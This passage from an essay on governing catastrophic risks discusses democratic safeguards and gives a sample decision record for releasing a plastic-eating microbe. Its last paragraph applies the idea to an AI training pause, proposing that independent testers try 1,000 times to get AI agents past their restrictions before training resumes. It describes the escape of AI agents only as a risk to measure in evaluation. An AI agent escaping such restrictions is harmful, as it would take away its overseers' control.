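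Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. The world is still divided into unequal states, and a powerful one could present its own interests as everyone's. That is a reason to check whether the people a measure would restrict had any part in approving it, and whether those proposing it would accept the same inspections. It doesn't show that states should avoid cooperating against shared dangers.

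Cremer and Kemp's main safeguard is democracy, including assemblies in which ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to take. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept a danger that could kill them. The second claim is doubtful, because voters in several democracies have for decades elected governments that kept nuclear weapons. Elections still give voters a way to end a bad precaution. A citizens' assembly cannot meet during a fast-moving emergency, but it could decide beforehand which powers a government may use and when they expire.

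### A decision record

A written record lets later reviewers judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. For the microbe, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Delay release until October 2031 and hold trials in sealed tanks |
| Framing | Civilizational: a worldwide famine. The assessment did not consider whether people have a right to alter the sea |
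| Evidence | Tests on 40 species of plankton, three of which died. Experts put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 10% |
| Rule | Highest expected value throughout the experts' range, provided that the trials miss fewer than 5% of dangerous microbes |
| Dissent | The fisheries minister would ban the microbe, because other countries share the danger and had no say. The environment minister would release it, because plastic does damage every year |
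| Review date | October 2028. The government's power to seize private stocks of the microbe ends then unless parliament renews it |
| Findings that would reverse the choice | Release if new evidence puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.4%. Ban if the trials miss 5% or more of microbes known to be harmful |

The dissent deserves to be examined as carefully as the decision. Neither minister disputes the experts' range of estimates, so more tests on plankton would not resolve their disagreement. The fisheries minister might change position if other coastal states agreed to the trials.

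Such a record can easily become useless if its conditions for reversing the decision are vague. For a pause like OpenAI's in September, "when we are confident in our safeguards" would not be specific enough. A better entry might say that training can resume after independent testers have tried 1,000 times to get agents past the restrictions and failed every time. The chance of escape in a similar attempt would then probably be below 0.3%, though the testers would know little about methods they had not thought to try.
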